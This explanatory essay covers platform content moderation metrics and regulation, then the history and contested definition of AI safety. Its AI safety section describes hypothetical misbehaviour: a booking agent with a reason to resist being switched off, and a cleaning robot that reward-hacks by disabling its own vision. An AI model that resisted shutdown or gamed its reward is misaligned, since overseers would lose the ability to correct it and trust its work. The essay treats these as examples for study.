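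Enforcing rules on users means trying to catch the people who misuse a product while leaving the product as it is. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, by contrast, designers should remove a hazard before they resort to guards or warnings. Platforms can also change the design. In 2020 WhatsApp stopped people from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many times, which slowed rumours without anyone having to judge whether they were true.

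The harms the journal covers also go beyond the engineering definition. Its priorities are child exploitation and intimate images shared without consent, suicide and self-harm, incitement and terrorism, hate speech and harassment, spam and fraud, and false information. A humiliating post may cause no physical injury, and a false rumour about a vaccine can harm people who never saw it.

The Digital Trust and Safety Partnership's 2023 definition, quoted in full in *Trust and Safety's Blindspots* (Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte, 2025), is broader still. It covers managing risks from content and conduct, reducing abuse, advocating for users' rights and protecting "brand safety", which means keeping advertisements away from material that would embarrass the advertiser. The definition therefore puts an advertiser's reputation under the same heading as a child's welfare, whereas an airline would not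 report losing customers over shabby cabins as a safety problem.

### From rule to appeal

Moderation begins with a policy. On 6 March 2020, for example, Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop people from profiting from the Covid-19 emergency. Facebook then had to decide whether the ban covered home-made cotton masks.

The next step is detection, which used to depend mostly on user reports. Software now does much of it in two ways. Hash matching turns an image into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of images that reviewers have already banned. Platforms share a database of these fingerprints for terrorist material. Hash matching can tolerate small changes, such as a crop, but cannot recognise a new image. A classifier can detect new material using a model trained on posts that people have labelled. It scores each new post on how likely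 it is to break a rule.

Some violations cannot be detected from a single post. Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, said on *The Sunday Show* (Hendrix, 2022) that much of what Russian influence operations posted around the 2016 American election was harmless in itself, such as colouring books of Bernie Sanders. The deception was in who was posting and how the accounts coordinated to amplify one another. Platforms therefore began to look for coordinated behaviour as well as forbidden content.

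In the third step, human reviewers check many of the users' reports and the posts that the software has flagged without high confidence. If a post's score is high enough, the software may act without human review. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers by 2019.

The platform must then choose an action. Besides deleting a post or closing an account, it can label the post, show it to fewer people, cut off its advertising income or block it in one country. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, sees these options as a way to make the response proportionate to the harm. She would also match the procedure to the penalty, so that someone who loses an account gets a much fuller hearing than someone whose post has a link to further information added.

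A user who disagrees can appeal, usually to another reviewer. Since 2020 a few of Facebook's cases have gone to the Oversight Board, a body the company created to review its decisions. In one quarter the board received 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts Facebook had removed as from people who wanted someone else's post removed. People care more about their own posts, and Douek sees no reason to think that Facebook was 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. Appeals, like pilots' voluntary reports, are therefore a poor measure of how often something goes wrong.

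### Prevalence, precision and recall

Platforms describe their performance with a few ratios that are easy to confuse. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted posts that it flags.

Suppose users publish a million posts, 1,000 of which break a rule. A classifier that catches 95% of those posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 950 posts correctly and 9,990 wrongly.

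| | Breaks the rule | Follows the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The precision is:

950/10,940 ≈ 9%

About 10 of every 11 flagged posts are innocent. The classifier rarely flags an innocent post, but there are 999 of them for each bad one.

Even if human reviewers judge 95% of the flagged posts correctly, they remove about 900 that break the rule and 500 that do not, so more than a third of the removals are wrong. The platform could instead raise the classifier's threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag only 999 acceptable posts, but it might catch only 70% of the posts that break the rule, missing 300 instead of 50. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both.

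Companies often quote the share of removed content that their software found. AEI's *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* reports that in March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress that AI was responsible for more than 95% of the hate speech the company took down. That figure doesn't measure how much hate speech stayed up. A site with 1,000 hateful posts could remove only 100 of them and still report 95% if its software found 95 of those 100. An internal estimate that the whistleblower Frances Haugen made public later that year suggested that Facebook was acting on only 3 to 5% of hate speech.

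Prevalence is harder to inflate. It is the share of all views on a platform that are views of rule-breaking content, so widely seen posts count more. Platforms estimate it by having reviewers judge the content shown in a random sample of views. If eight views in a sample of 10,000 show hate speech, the estimate is 0.08%. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.16%, so measuring rare harms precisely requires very large samples.

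Facebook estimated that hate speech made up 0.07 to 0.08% of content views in the last quarter of 2020. YouTube's nearest equivalent figure, which covers violations of any of its content rules, was 0.16 to 0.18% in the same period. The two figures are not comparable because each company measures against its own rules. In the first quarter of 2025, Facebook reported about 0.09% for violent and graphic content, or about 900,000 views in every billion.

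Prevalence covers only half of what engineers mean by risk, because it ignores severity. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. Facebook said the original video had about 4,000 views before the company removed it, far too few to affect prevalence across the platform. Within a day the company had also removed 1.5 million copies.

### Choosing which mistakes to make

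Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, about 1.1 million a day, excluding spam and fake accounts. If 99% of those decisions were right, Facebook would still have made 11,000 mistakes a day, not counting the bad posts it missed. Douek concludes that perfect moderation is impossible at this scale, so a platform can only decide what error rates are reasonable and which kind of error it prefers.

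In April 2020 the *New York Times* reported that the software enforcing Facebook's mask ban was blocking volunteers who sewed masks for medical workers, while BuzzFeed found that scammers' mask advertisements were still getting through. A stricter filter would have caught more scammers but also blocked more volunteers. The Pluralistic blog post *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022) lists similar mistakes, including the removal of history videos during a purge of Holocaust denial and of a picture of Captain America punching a Nazi.

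Whether a platform would rather restrict too much speech or too little can change with the circumstances. Before some elections, Facebook used what it called "break-glass" measures, which slowed the spread of posts and enforced rules on inflammatory or false content more strictly. The company accepted that the measures would suppress more legitimate speech and judged this justified while violence seemed likely. It said it did not keep them in place all year because of that suppression.

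Failures on online platforms are so common that a company can measure their rate within days, but nobody has agreed on what the rate should be. Aviation regulators have set a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which is too rare to test.

*Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) argues that the most important moderation decisions come before the ruling on any single post, when a company chooses how far posts can spread, where to set a classifier's threshold or when to act on a government's tip. People usually picture moderation as a court system, with rules as laws and moderators as judges, and legislators who see it this way try to make platforms accountable by giving each user reasons, a hearing and an appeal. Douek calls the result "accountability theatre". Restoring a wrongly deleted post does not fix the earlier choice that may have led to its deletion.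 Her proposals, which the law review site Jotwell discusses, include separating the roles of staff who might have conflicting aims, publishing more data and auditing whole systems.

Kate Klonick, whose earlier article Douek had criticised, objected strongly in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (Klonick, 2023). She shows that scholars, herself included, had been describing moderation as a complex system for years, and that Douek hardly uses the literature on systems thinking. Her more important objection is that playing down individual rights could undo hard-won protections, and is unnecessary because appeals and system-wide checks complement each other.

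Klonick is convincing on the history and on the need for both appeals and audits. An audit showing that mistakes are rare doesn't help a shopkeeper who loses her account by mistake. But Douek's evidence on appeals still holds, so a platform that learns only from appeals will learn mostly about posts it wrongly removed.

### Safety and freedom of expression

Agustina Del Campo and Ramiro Álvarez Ugarte, who study freedom of expression at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, object that the field consistently errs towards safety over freedom because of its incentives. Removing too much reduces the risk of lawsuits in countries where platforms have weaker immunity than in the United States, and lets a company apply one set of rules worldwide. Advertisers want a pleasant setting, and mainstream users are the largest market. Few advertisers will complain when posts expressing unpopular opinions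 disappear, so people with those opinions lose out. Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte also doubt Klonick's finding that companies hold free speech values, and argue that any such values come second.

They test the practice against the American Convention on Human Rights of 1969. The convention prohibits prior censorship, and the court that applies it requires restrictions on speech to be clear and precise. Platform rules are often vague and change frequently. Under the prevailing interpretation in the region, a state may restrict hateful speech only if it is linked to violence or to calls for imminent lawless action. Most platforms' rules are closer to European law, which allows more restrictions, and they apply to Latin American users as well.

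Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte acknowledge a weak point in the legal argument. Human rights treaties mainly bind states, and the United Nations principles on business and human rights give companies a responsibility without making them liable. Platforms also have to restrict speech in ways no government could. For example, a gardening forum needs to keep out posts about cars. Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte want companies to adopt a narrower idea of safety, limited by human rights standards. They accept that this will probably lead to more harm, and suggest legal action against harassment and better tools for blocking other users.

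The first argument for the field is that abuse drives people away. Citron and Penney (2024), in *Empowering Speech by Moderating It*, reject the assumption that moderation has no benefit for free expression. A woman who stops posting because strangers have published her address has lost her freedom to speak, even though no one censored her posts. Usenet's decline also suggests that a space with little central control can become useless to most of its users. Even Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte concede that, under their approach, some users may feel disturbed enough to censor themselves.

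The objection is therefore strongest where the rules concern opinions and the definitions are loose, as with misinformation or "borderline" content. It has much less force against rules on fraud, threats or the sexual abuse of children, which make up a large part of moderation. Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci suggest giving users a larger role in deciding what is allowed, as in Reddit's volunteer-run communities. However, a majority of users could be just as hard on unpopular opinions as an advertiser.

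### From company practice to legal duty

The European Union has since made trust and safety a legal obligation through its Digital Services Act of 2022. The Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, taking account of severity and probability. These risks include the spread of illegal content and damage to elections, public health, children and fundamental rights. Those rights include freedom of expression, so a platform that removes too much content also creates a risk under the Act.

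Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a very large platform must take reasonable and proportionate measures against the risks it identifies and pay for an independent audit each year. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the European Commission issued the first fine under the Act, €120 million against X (formerly Twitter), for transparency failures, including misleading account verification.

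The Act also requires platforms to give individual users reasons for a decision and at least six months to complain about it. Douek mocked the six-month period when the Act was still a draft, because few people care about a Facebook post half a year later.

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological harm" and applies to small services as well as large ones. The regulator, Ofcom, tells companies to estimate how likely each kind of illegal content is to appear on their service and how much harm it could do, then to choose measures, record them and review the assessment. These duties took effect in March 2025. Since July 2025, services that children are likely to use have also had to protect them from some lawful material, such as posts that encourage self-harm. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

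Neither law sets a maximum prevalence. The duty to do what is proportionate is closer to Britain's ALARP principle than to the American nuclear goal of 0.1%. Companies first judge how much risk is tolerable, and a regulator can now challenge that judgement. How far either law covers chatbots is disputed.

Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte think the European categories are too broad and push companies to act against speech that human rights law protects. They also note that in the first published assessments, most companies listed their existing trust-and-safety programmes as the measures the law required. This could mean that the programmes were already adequate, or that the companies just relabelled them as legal compliance. Readers cannot tell which from a description of a programme, because it does not show how much the programme reduced the risk.

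### Staff cuts and Meta's change of course

*The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026) describes the field's rise and what has happened to it since. Danielle Citron had advised technology companies for years, and Ari Waldman had studied, as an outsider, how they respond to law. By the mid-2010s, the largest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors working on trust and safety. The field's professional association later passed 2,000 members. For decades, the companies had cited these teams when arguing against stricter laws.

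Companies have since dismissed many of these employees and removed safety features. Citron and Waldman say that the field is changing more than collapsing. Its goal has shifted from healthy online spaces to legal compliance, and paperwork has replaced collaboration.

A critic in Tech Policy Press' *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?* (2025) thought that this explanation neglected politics. In the critic's view, the recent spread of violent hate speech and non-consensual nudity comes from companies that do not seem to care about the consequences, and has little to do with a culture of compliance. The criticism fits the American companies' retreat better, since the United States has no equivalent of the Digital Services Act. Citron and Waldman's account is more useful for understanding the teams that remain, whose work now has to satisfy European regulators.

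Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced the clearest change of policy on 7 January 2025. It replaced its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users, and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. Users may now, for instance, call people mentally ill because of their sexual orientation. Meta also limited its automated searches to illegal and severe violations, relied on users' reports for lesser ones, and required more certainty before its software removed a post.

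Zuckerberg described the last part as a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but take down fewer innocent people's posts. Meta said it removed millions of pieces of content every day in December 2024, and that one or two in every 10 of those removals may have been mistakes.

Meta's own figures moved in the direction he predicted. It reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the first increase to a burst of sharing in March and the second partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta said that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more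 than 87% on Instagram were correct.

The increases are small in absolute terms, although violent content rose by at least a quarter. The hate speech figures from before and after January 2025 measure different things, because insults that the new rules allow no longer count as violations. The reported prevalence could therefore fall even if users were seeing more of what the old rules prohibited.

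## AI safety as a research field, and the dispute over what it covers, 2000s to 2026

Trust-and-safety teams deal with abuse that happens every day, but some of the first AI safety researchers studied machines that nobody had built yet and that might one day escape human control. A second group came from ordinary machine learning and wanted to prevent accidents with systems that companies were already building. Both groups called their work "AI safety", which is one reason people still disagree about what it covers.

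### Machines that people cannot control

In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that more capable machines would bring "the dominance of the machine" nearer. Organisations devoted to the problem appeared about four decades later. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought their argument to a wide audience.

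The argument starts from the claim that intelligence and good aims are independent, so a very capable machine could pursue almost any aim. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. The second claim, instrumental convergence, is that most aims give an agent the same intermediate goals, such as gathering resources and staying switched on. For example, a future hospital booking agent whose only aim is to fill appointments can't fill any once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, although nobody programmed it to protect itself. Finally, designers probably cannot write down everything they care about. In MIRI's words, a system with incomplete objectives will likely have "incentives that catastrophically conflict with what we actually want". If it is also more capable than the people overseeing it, they may be unable to correct it.

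This general reasoning about agents shows that a certain kind of agent would have a reason to resist correction, but not whether training produces such agents. In the 2000s, the early researchers had nothing to test. They also took little from safety engineering, which starts from a system that someone can describe.

### Accidents with a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wanted problems they could test. The paper argued that debates about superintelligence could become needlessly speculative, and that people could discuss accidents without invoking such scenarios. It defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" by AI systems in real use, caused by poor design.

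They grouped accidents by where the design goes wrong, and illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

- **The designer chose the wrong objective.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route (a negative side effect). Or, if it earns a reward for seeing no mess, it disables its own vision (reward hacking).
- **The objective is right but too expensive to check often.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object. Finding ways to supervise it with few checks is called scalable oversight.
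- **The objective is right but the robot learns badly.** It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or brings habits from the office to a factory where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

Obvious remedies tend to fail. A designer could penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, but the robot would then try to stop people from changing things too. Comparing the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing seems better, but this fails when the robot is carrying a heavy box and doing nothing means dropping it. The designer could also limit the robot's influence, using a measure from information theory. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not.

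Distributional shift has a partial mathematical remedy, which is to give each training example a weight:

weight = share of such cases in use / share of such cases in training

Suppose one training image in 10 was taken at night, but half the images the system processes in use will be night images. Each night image in the training set then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each daytime image 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. This method assumes that the correct label for a given image is the same in training and in use, which Amodei and colleagues call a very strong and untestable assumption. The method is also unreliable when training and use differ greatly. If fog appears in one training image in 10,000 but in one in 10 during use, each foggy training image gets a weight of 1,000, so a single wrong label can distort the result.

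The paper took the idea of an accident from engineering, along with a few tools, such as checking that a system can always return to a safe state. It praised the formal verification of an American aircraft collision-avoidance system, but noted that such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning. It did not use fault trees or set a tolerable level of risk. It treated fairness, privacy, security and deliberate abuse as related but separate problems.

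The definition also makes what counts as an accident depend on the designer's intention. If a benefits office knowingly accepts that its model will delay payments to honest families, the delay harms them but would hardly count as an accident. Raji and Dobbe's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases to find what such a scheme leaves out. Dobbe argues elsewhere that the causes of harm lie partly in organisations.

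### Safety as less risk and less ignorance

The other 2016 paper, Varshney's *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, borrowed much more from engineering, including a definition of safety as reducing both the risk of harmful events and the "epistemic uncertainty" about them, which is ignorance that more knowledge could in principle remove. This uncertainty matters because many hazards have no known probability, as Hansson had argued about engineering in general. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity is above some threshold.

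Standard machine learning deals with only part of this. It looks for the model with the lowest average error on the training examples:

average error = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Here m is the number of examples, h(x) is the model's prediction for case x, y is the correct answer, and L measures how far apart they are. Varshney points out that the training examples may come from different conditions than those in which people use the model, and that rare cases may be missing. An average can also hide a great deal. Suppose a diagnostic model is wrong for 0.5% of ordinary patients and for half of those with a rare combination of symptoms, who make up 1% of the total:

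0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 1%

A model that is right 99% of the time overall is no better than a coin toss for the patients with that combination. The loss function L also usually doesn't weight errors by their consequences, so missing a cancer can count the same as missing a cold.

Varshney matched four general strategies of safety engineering with methods in machine learning.

| Strategy | Engineering example | Counterpart in machine learning |
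|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | Models that people can interpret; leaving out inputs that do not cause the outcome |
| Safety reserves | A beam that can carry more than its expected load | Training for the worst plausible conditions instead of the average |
| Safe fail | An electrical fuse | Declining to predict and passing the case to a person |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training and warning signs | Interfaces that prevent mistakes; open code and data |

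Under the third strategy, a model usually declines a case that lies close to the boundary between two answers. Where there were no training examples, that boundary is a guess, so the model can be confident and wrong. Varshney therefore recommends always sending cases with rare combinations of features to a person.

The paper limits safety to what it calls Type A applications, such as diagnosis, loans and prison sentences. It excludes Type B applications, such as choosing the top news story for a web portal, on the grounds that mistakes do little harm and there is plenty of data. This distinction is harder to defend now that the EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess how their recommendation systems affect elections and children. A system that makes billions of recommendations can do damage even if a single bad one does little harm.

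Varshney treated fairness as a kind of safety reserve, so that the risk to a protected group may not exceed the risk to others by more than a set factor. The other founding paper published that year put fairness outside safety.

### How the two origins mixed

The two groups were never fully separate. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with threats to humanity's survival, helped to fund Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. Two of his co-authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

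By 2021 the vocabulary of long-term risk had merged with that of the five problems Amodei and colleagues set out in 2016. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes the field as focused on long-term risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It then explains the field through the five problems, which had been chosen partly to avoid speculation about such risks. Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues proposed a wider list that year: robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which covers the setting in which people use a system. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) draws on their work to explain that the field needs its own methods because software safety engineering assumes that people explicitly programmed the system's control structure.

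### Counting papers and studying people

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed AI safety papers to find out what the research covers. They searched two large databases for papers that combined a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage of a system's life. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. They excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motive or concerned one narrow application, which left 383. They read these in full, added keywords to each, and grouped them by the risks they addressed.

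| Rank | Type of risk | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noise and outliers | Mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data |
| 2 | Lack of monitoring | Models whose workings nobody can inspect; privacy violations |
| 3 | System misspecification | Wrong or outdated requirements |
| 4 | Lack of control enforcement | Agents whose goals differ from people's |
| 5 | Unsafe exploration | Damage done while learning by trial and error |
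| 6 | Adversarial attacks | Inputs or training data designed to cause errors |
| 7 | Non-stationary distributions | Conditions that change over time |
| 8 | Undesirable behaviour | Agents that resist correction or modify themselves; superintelligence |

The smallest category contains the extinction papers, although the fourth-largest also includes concern about control. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues older work on safe technology, and that its breadth is a reason not to equate it with existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation). In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published by Tech Policy Press, Kasirzadeh adds that a narrow focus on existential risk sidelines the engineers who repair today's brittle systems and makes practical lawmakers suspect that AI safety is science fiction.

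The ranking is good evidence about peer-reviewed papers but weaker evidence about the field, because the method favours one of the two origins. "Robust" is a common term in statistics, so searching for it brings in many papers on noisy data. The search also left out web forums and most preprints and company research, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. It ended on 1 November 2023, so it misses the rapid growth since then.

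*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes a community that formed around the ideas of existential risk, AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. These ideas spread through careers advice, web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues found that the community's members generally want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly describes researchers who built their own intellectual community outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems.

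A study of this kind can explain how a belief spreads and who funds it, but not how common it is. Ahmed and colleagues also deliberately left out parallel communities. Their findings are therefore compatible with the review's. Most peer-reviewed papers about safe AI deal with present systems, while many of the people who call themselves AI safety researchers care most about future ones.

Surveys of AI researchers in general are just as easy to misread. Karanam, of University College London, read thousands of their written answers about what concerned them. Only 3% were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, and this concern did not make the top ten. But researchers can take a risk seriously even if it isn't their main worry. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the group AI Impacts, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe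 loss of human control at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

### Has the word spread?

Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" in AI has undergone concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of words connected with harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child. The term later expanded vertically to milder acts, such as single or unintentional ones, and horizontally to new settings, such as offices and the internet.

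They find that "safety" in AI has spread horizontally beyond health, property and the environment to injustice (such as biased hiring software and damage to democracy) and existential risk. It has also spread vertically to include effects on mood and emotional wellbeing, such as dependence on a chatbot.

A broad definition of AI safety may help analysts notice how one harm leads to another, and it requires anyone who claims that a system is safe to say which harms they mean. But a field that takes on every harm may do none of its work well. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, complained in 2023 that governments had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the American workplace safety agency to deal with discrimination and layoffs too. A vague definition also lets a company present an ordinary improvement in its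 model as progress on safety.

Fearnley and Habli support their case with quotations from reports, papers and laws, but don't measure how usage changed. They cite the EU's AI Act as banning manipulation likely to cause "physical or psychological harm", but that wording comes from the 2021 proposal. The final Act says "significant harm", which raises the threshold for severity but covers a wider range of harms, and its preamble mentions financial interests.

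Existential risk is a poor fit for the theory of concept creep, in which one community's word gradually widens. The people around MIRI were already worried about extinction when they started to speak of AI safety, so they were not stretching an engineer's definition. Human extinction is also a harm to health by any engineering standard, though Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk includes subtler losses, such as people no longer directing their own lives. Concept creep describes the spread of "safety" to injustice and wellbeing much better.

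### Everything harmful, or only catastrophe?

Some people want "safety" to have a broader meaning. In a 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led White House work on a proposed AI Bill of Rights, argued that companies and governments use advanced technology for profit and power at the expense of rights, justice and democracy. "Making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too," they wrote. On this view, a system that does exactly what it is told is still unsafe if the wrong people are giving the instructions.

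Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing three definitions of the field. Their Safety Conception includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to disasters from future systems, and the Engineering Conception limits it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering. They ask which definition best explains why the field's central topics belong together, and which would do most to reduce harm.

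On the first test, they argue that both narrower definitions exclude too much. Research on how models work or how attackers fool them applies to harms of every size. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because both were in its training text. The engineering definition would exclude the philosophical arguments about power-seeking machines that part of the field began with.

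For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each using one of the definitions to set its priorities. The community that judges every project by how much harm it is expected to prevent does best, because the others rule out some good projects in advance. They therefore want AI companies to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams, and want funders to accept work that does not mention catastrophe. Their definition still leaves out research on who may legitimately hold power, or on how AI could help people flourish, unless that research aims to reduce harm.

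The argument from shared methods is convincing. The second argument assumes much of what it needs to prove, because a community that always picks the most useful project will outperform one that does not. Real research groups have limited attention and compete for money, and a narrow task can help them. Nuclear regulators would not necessarily prevent more deaths if they were also responsible for road accidents.

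Advocates of a narrower focus start from the size of the possible loss. The AI Alignment Forum, a website for researchers, says it exists mainly because misaligned AI "may pose the greatest risk to our civilization that has ever arisen". Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, warned in 2020 that people could end up as "only Earth's second most powerful 'species'" and lose the ability to build a future worth having. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, several of them prominent AI researchers, described "The AI Safety Problem" as the possibility that advanced AI will threaten human survival or permanently disempower people.

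Two arguments favour giving the risk of extinction its own researchers. First, even a 1% chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 80 million lives among eight billion people, far more than most other harms on the list. Second, aviation became safe by investigating crashes, but nobody would be left to investigate an extinction. However, the 1% is a guess about an event without precedent, and a guess of one in a million would give an expected loss of 8,000 lives. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophe would still come first under their definition if it deserved to, though they suspect it does not.

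The case for having researchers who specialize in catastrophic AI risks is therefore stronger than the case for reserving the term "AI safety" for their work. Pandemic researchers, similarly, do useful work without insisting that public health covers only pandemics.

### Governments take up the word and drop it

The British government made "AI safety" a diplomatic term when it held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to Fearnley and Habli, the government's discussion paper divided the risks into societal harms (including bias and disruption to jobs), misuse and loss of control. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had asked for an "expansive" definition of this kind. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the summit's declaration, which prompted Tasioulas's response.

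Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute at about the same time. The British one counted biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety. The American one, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was meant to improve understanding of the risks from advanced AI and ways to reduce them.

The American and British governments moved away from the term "AI safety" in early 2025. The summits that followed Bletchley had already dropped "safety" from their titles. At the AI Action Summit in Paris that February, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such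 as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

The minister responsible, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change", and much of it did not. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. A report it published that December covered political persuasion and people's use of chatbots for emotional support, along with biology and hacking. Alignment is an odd fit for a security body, because a badly trained model that pursues the wrong aim involves no human attacker. Some researchers therefore treat the model itself as the possible attacker. The institute still had its new name in autumn 2026, and bias was the only harm on its earlier list that the government had explicitly removed.

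The American change was more openly political. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that new instructions to the US AI Safety Institute's outside partners no longer mentioned "AI safety" or "AI fairness" and included a request to reduce "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and said that the old standards would no longer limit innovators.

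The center still had to test models, under voluntary agreements with companies, for dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It now also had to assess foreign AI systems and resist "burdensome" regulation of American companies abroad. Its work still covered political content. When it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September, it measured how easily attackers could hijack them and how often their answers repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives.

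In December 2025 the international network that the safety institutes had formed a year earlier also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

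## Chatbots: platform moderation becomes model safety, 2020 to 2026

Companies that released public chatbots had to decide what content about suicide, drugs or elections their chatbots could produce. Research on machines escaping human control offered little help, but trust-and-safety teams at online platforms had been writing rules on such subjects for years. AI companies adopted much of their approach, and refusals, in which a chatbot declines to answer all or part of a request, became the most visible form of AI safety.

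### From platforms to AI companies

In 2020 researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI measured how often language models produced abusive text. For this study, *RealToxicityPrompts*, they scored the output with Perspective, software that Google had developed to help websites moderate readers' comments.

Staff also moved from platforms to AI companies. Dave Willner, who wrote Facebook's early rulebook, later worked on trust-and-safety policy for ChatGPT at OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* The hidden labour of moderation carried over too. An outsourcing firm in Kenya labelled tens of thousands of passages for OpenAI, because a filter needs examples of what to block. Some described child abuse, murder and torture. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, by a former member of Meta's generative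 AI team, compares the work to repeating 15 years of moderation decisions at high speed.

The categories of harm changed somewhat as platform moderation became model safety. Meta publishes rules for Facebook posts and a list of harms for Llama Guard 3, a model it released in 2024 to screen chatbot conversations. Most of that list comes from MLCommons, an industry group.

| Subject | Llama Guard 3 | Facebook's Community Standards |
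|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation, self-harm, hate | A category for each | A section for each |
| Bullying and harassment | No separate category | A section |
| Spam | No category | A section |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | A category | No separate section |
| Medical, legal and financial advice | A category | No section |

Spam matters less for a chatbot than for a social media platform because spam has to reach many people, and a chatbot usually talks to one. Advice matters more because the company's own product gives it, whereas bad medical advice on Facebook comes from another user.

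*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the policies of 14 American tools that generate text or images. It sorts the banned content into four groups: content that harms people or public safety, content that violates privacy or copyright, misleading content, and sexual or violent content that is not suitable for everyone. Social networks often let users filter the last group, but many of the AI tools ban it.

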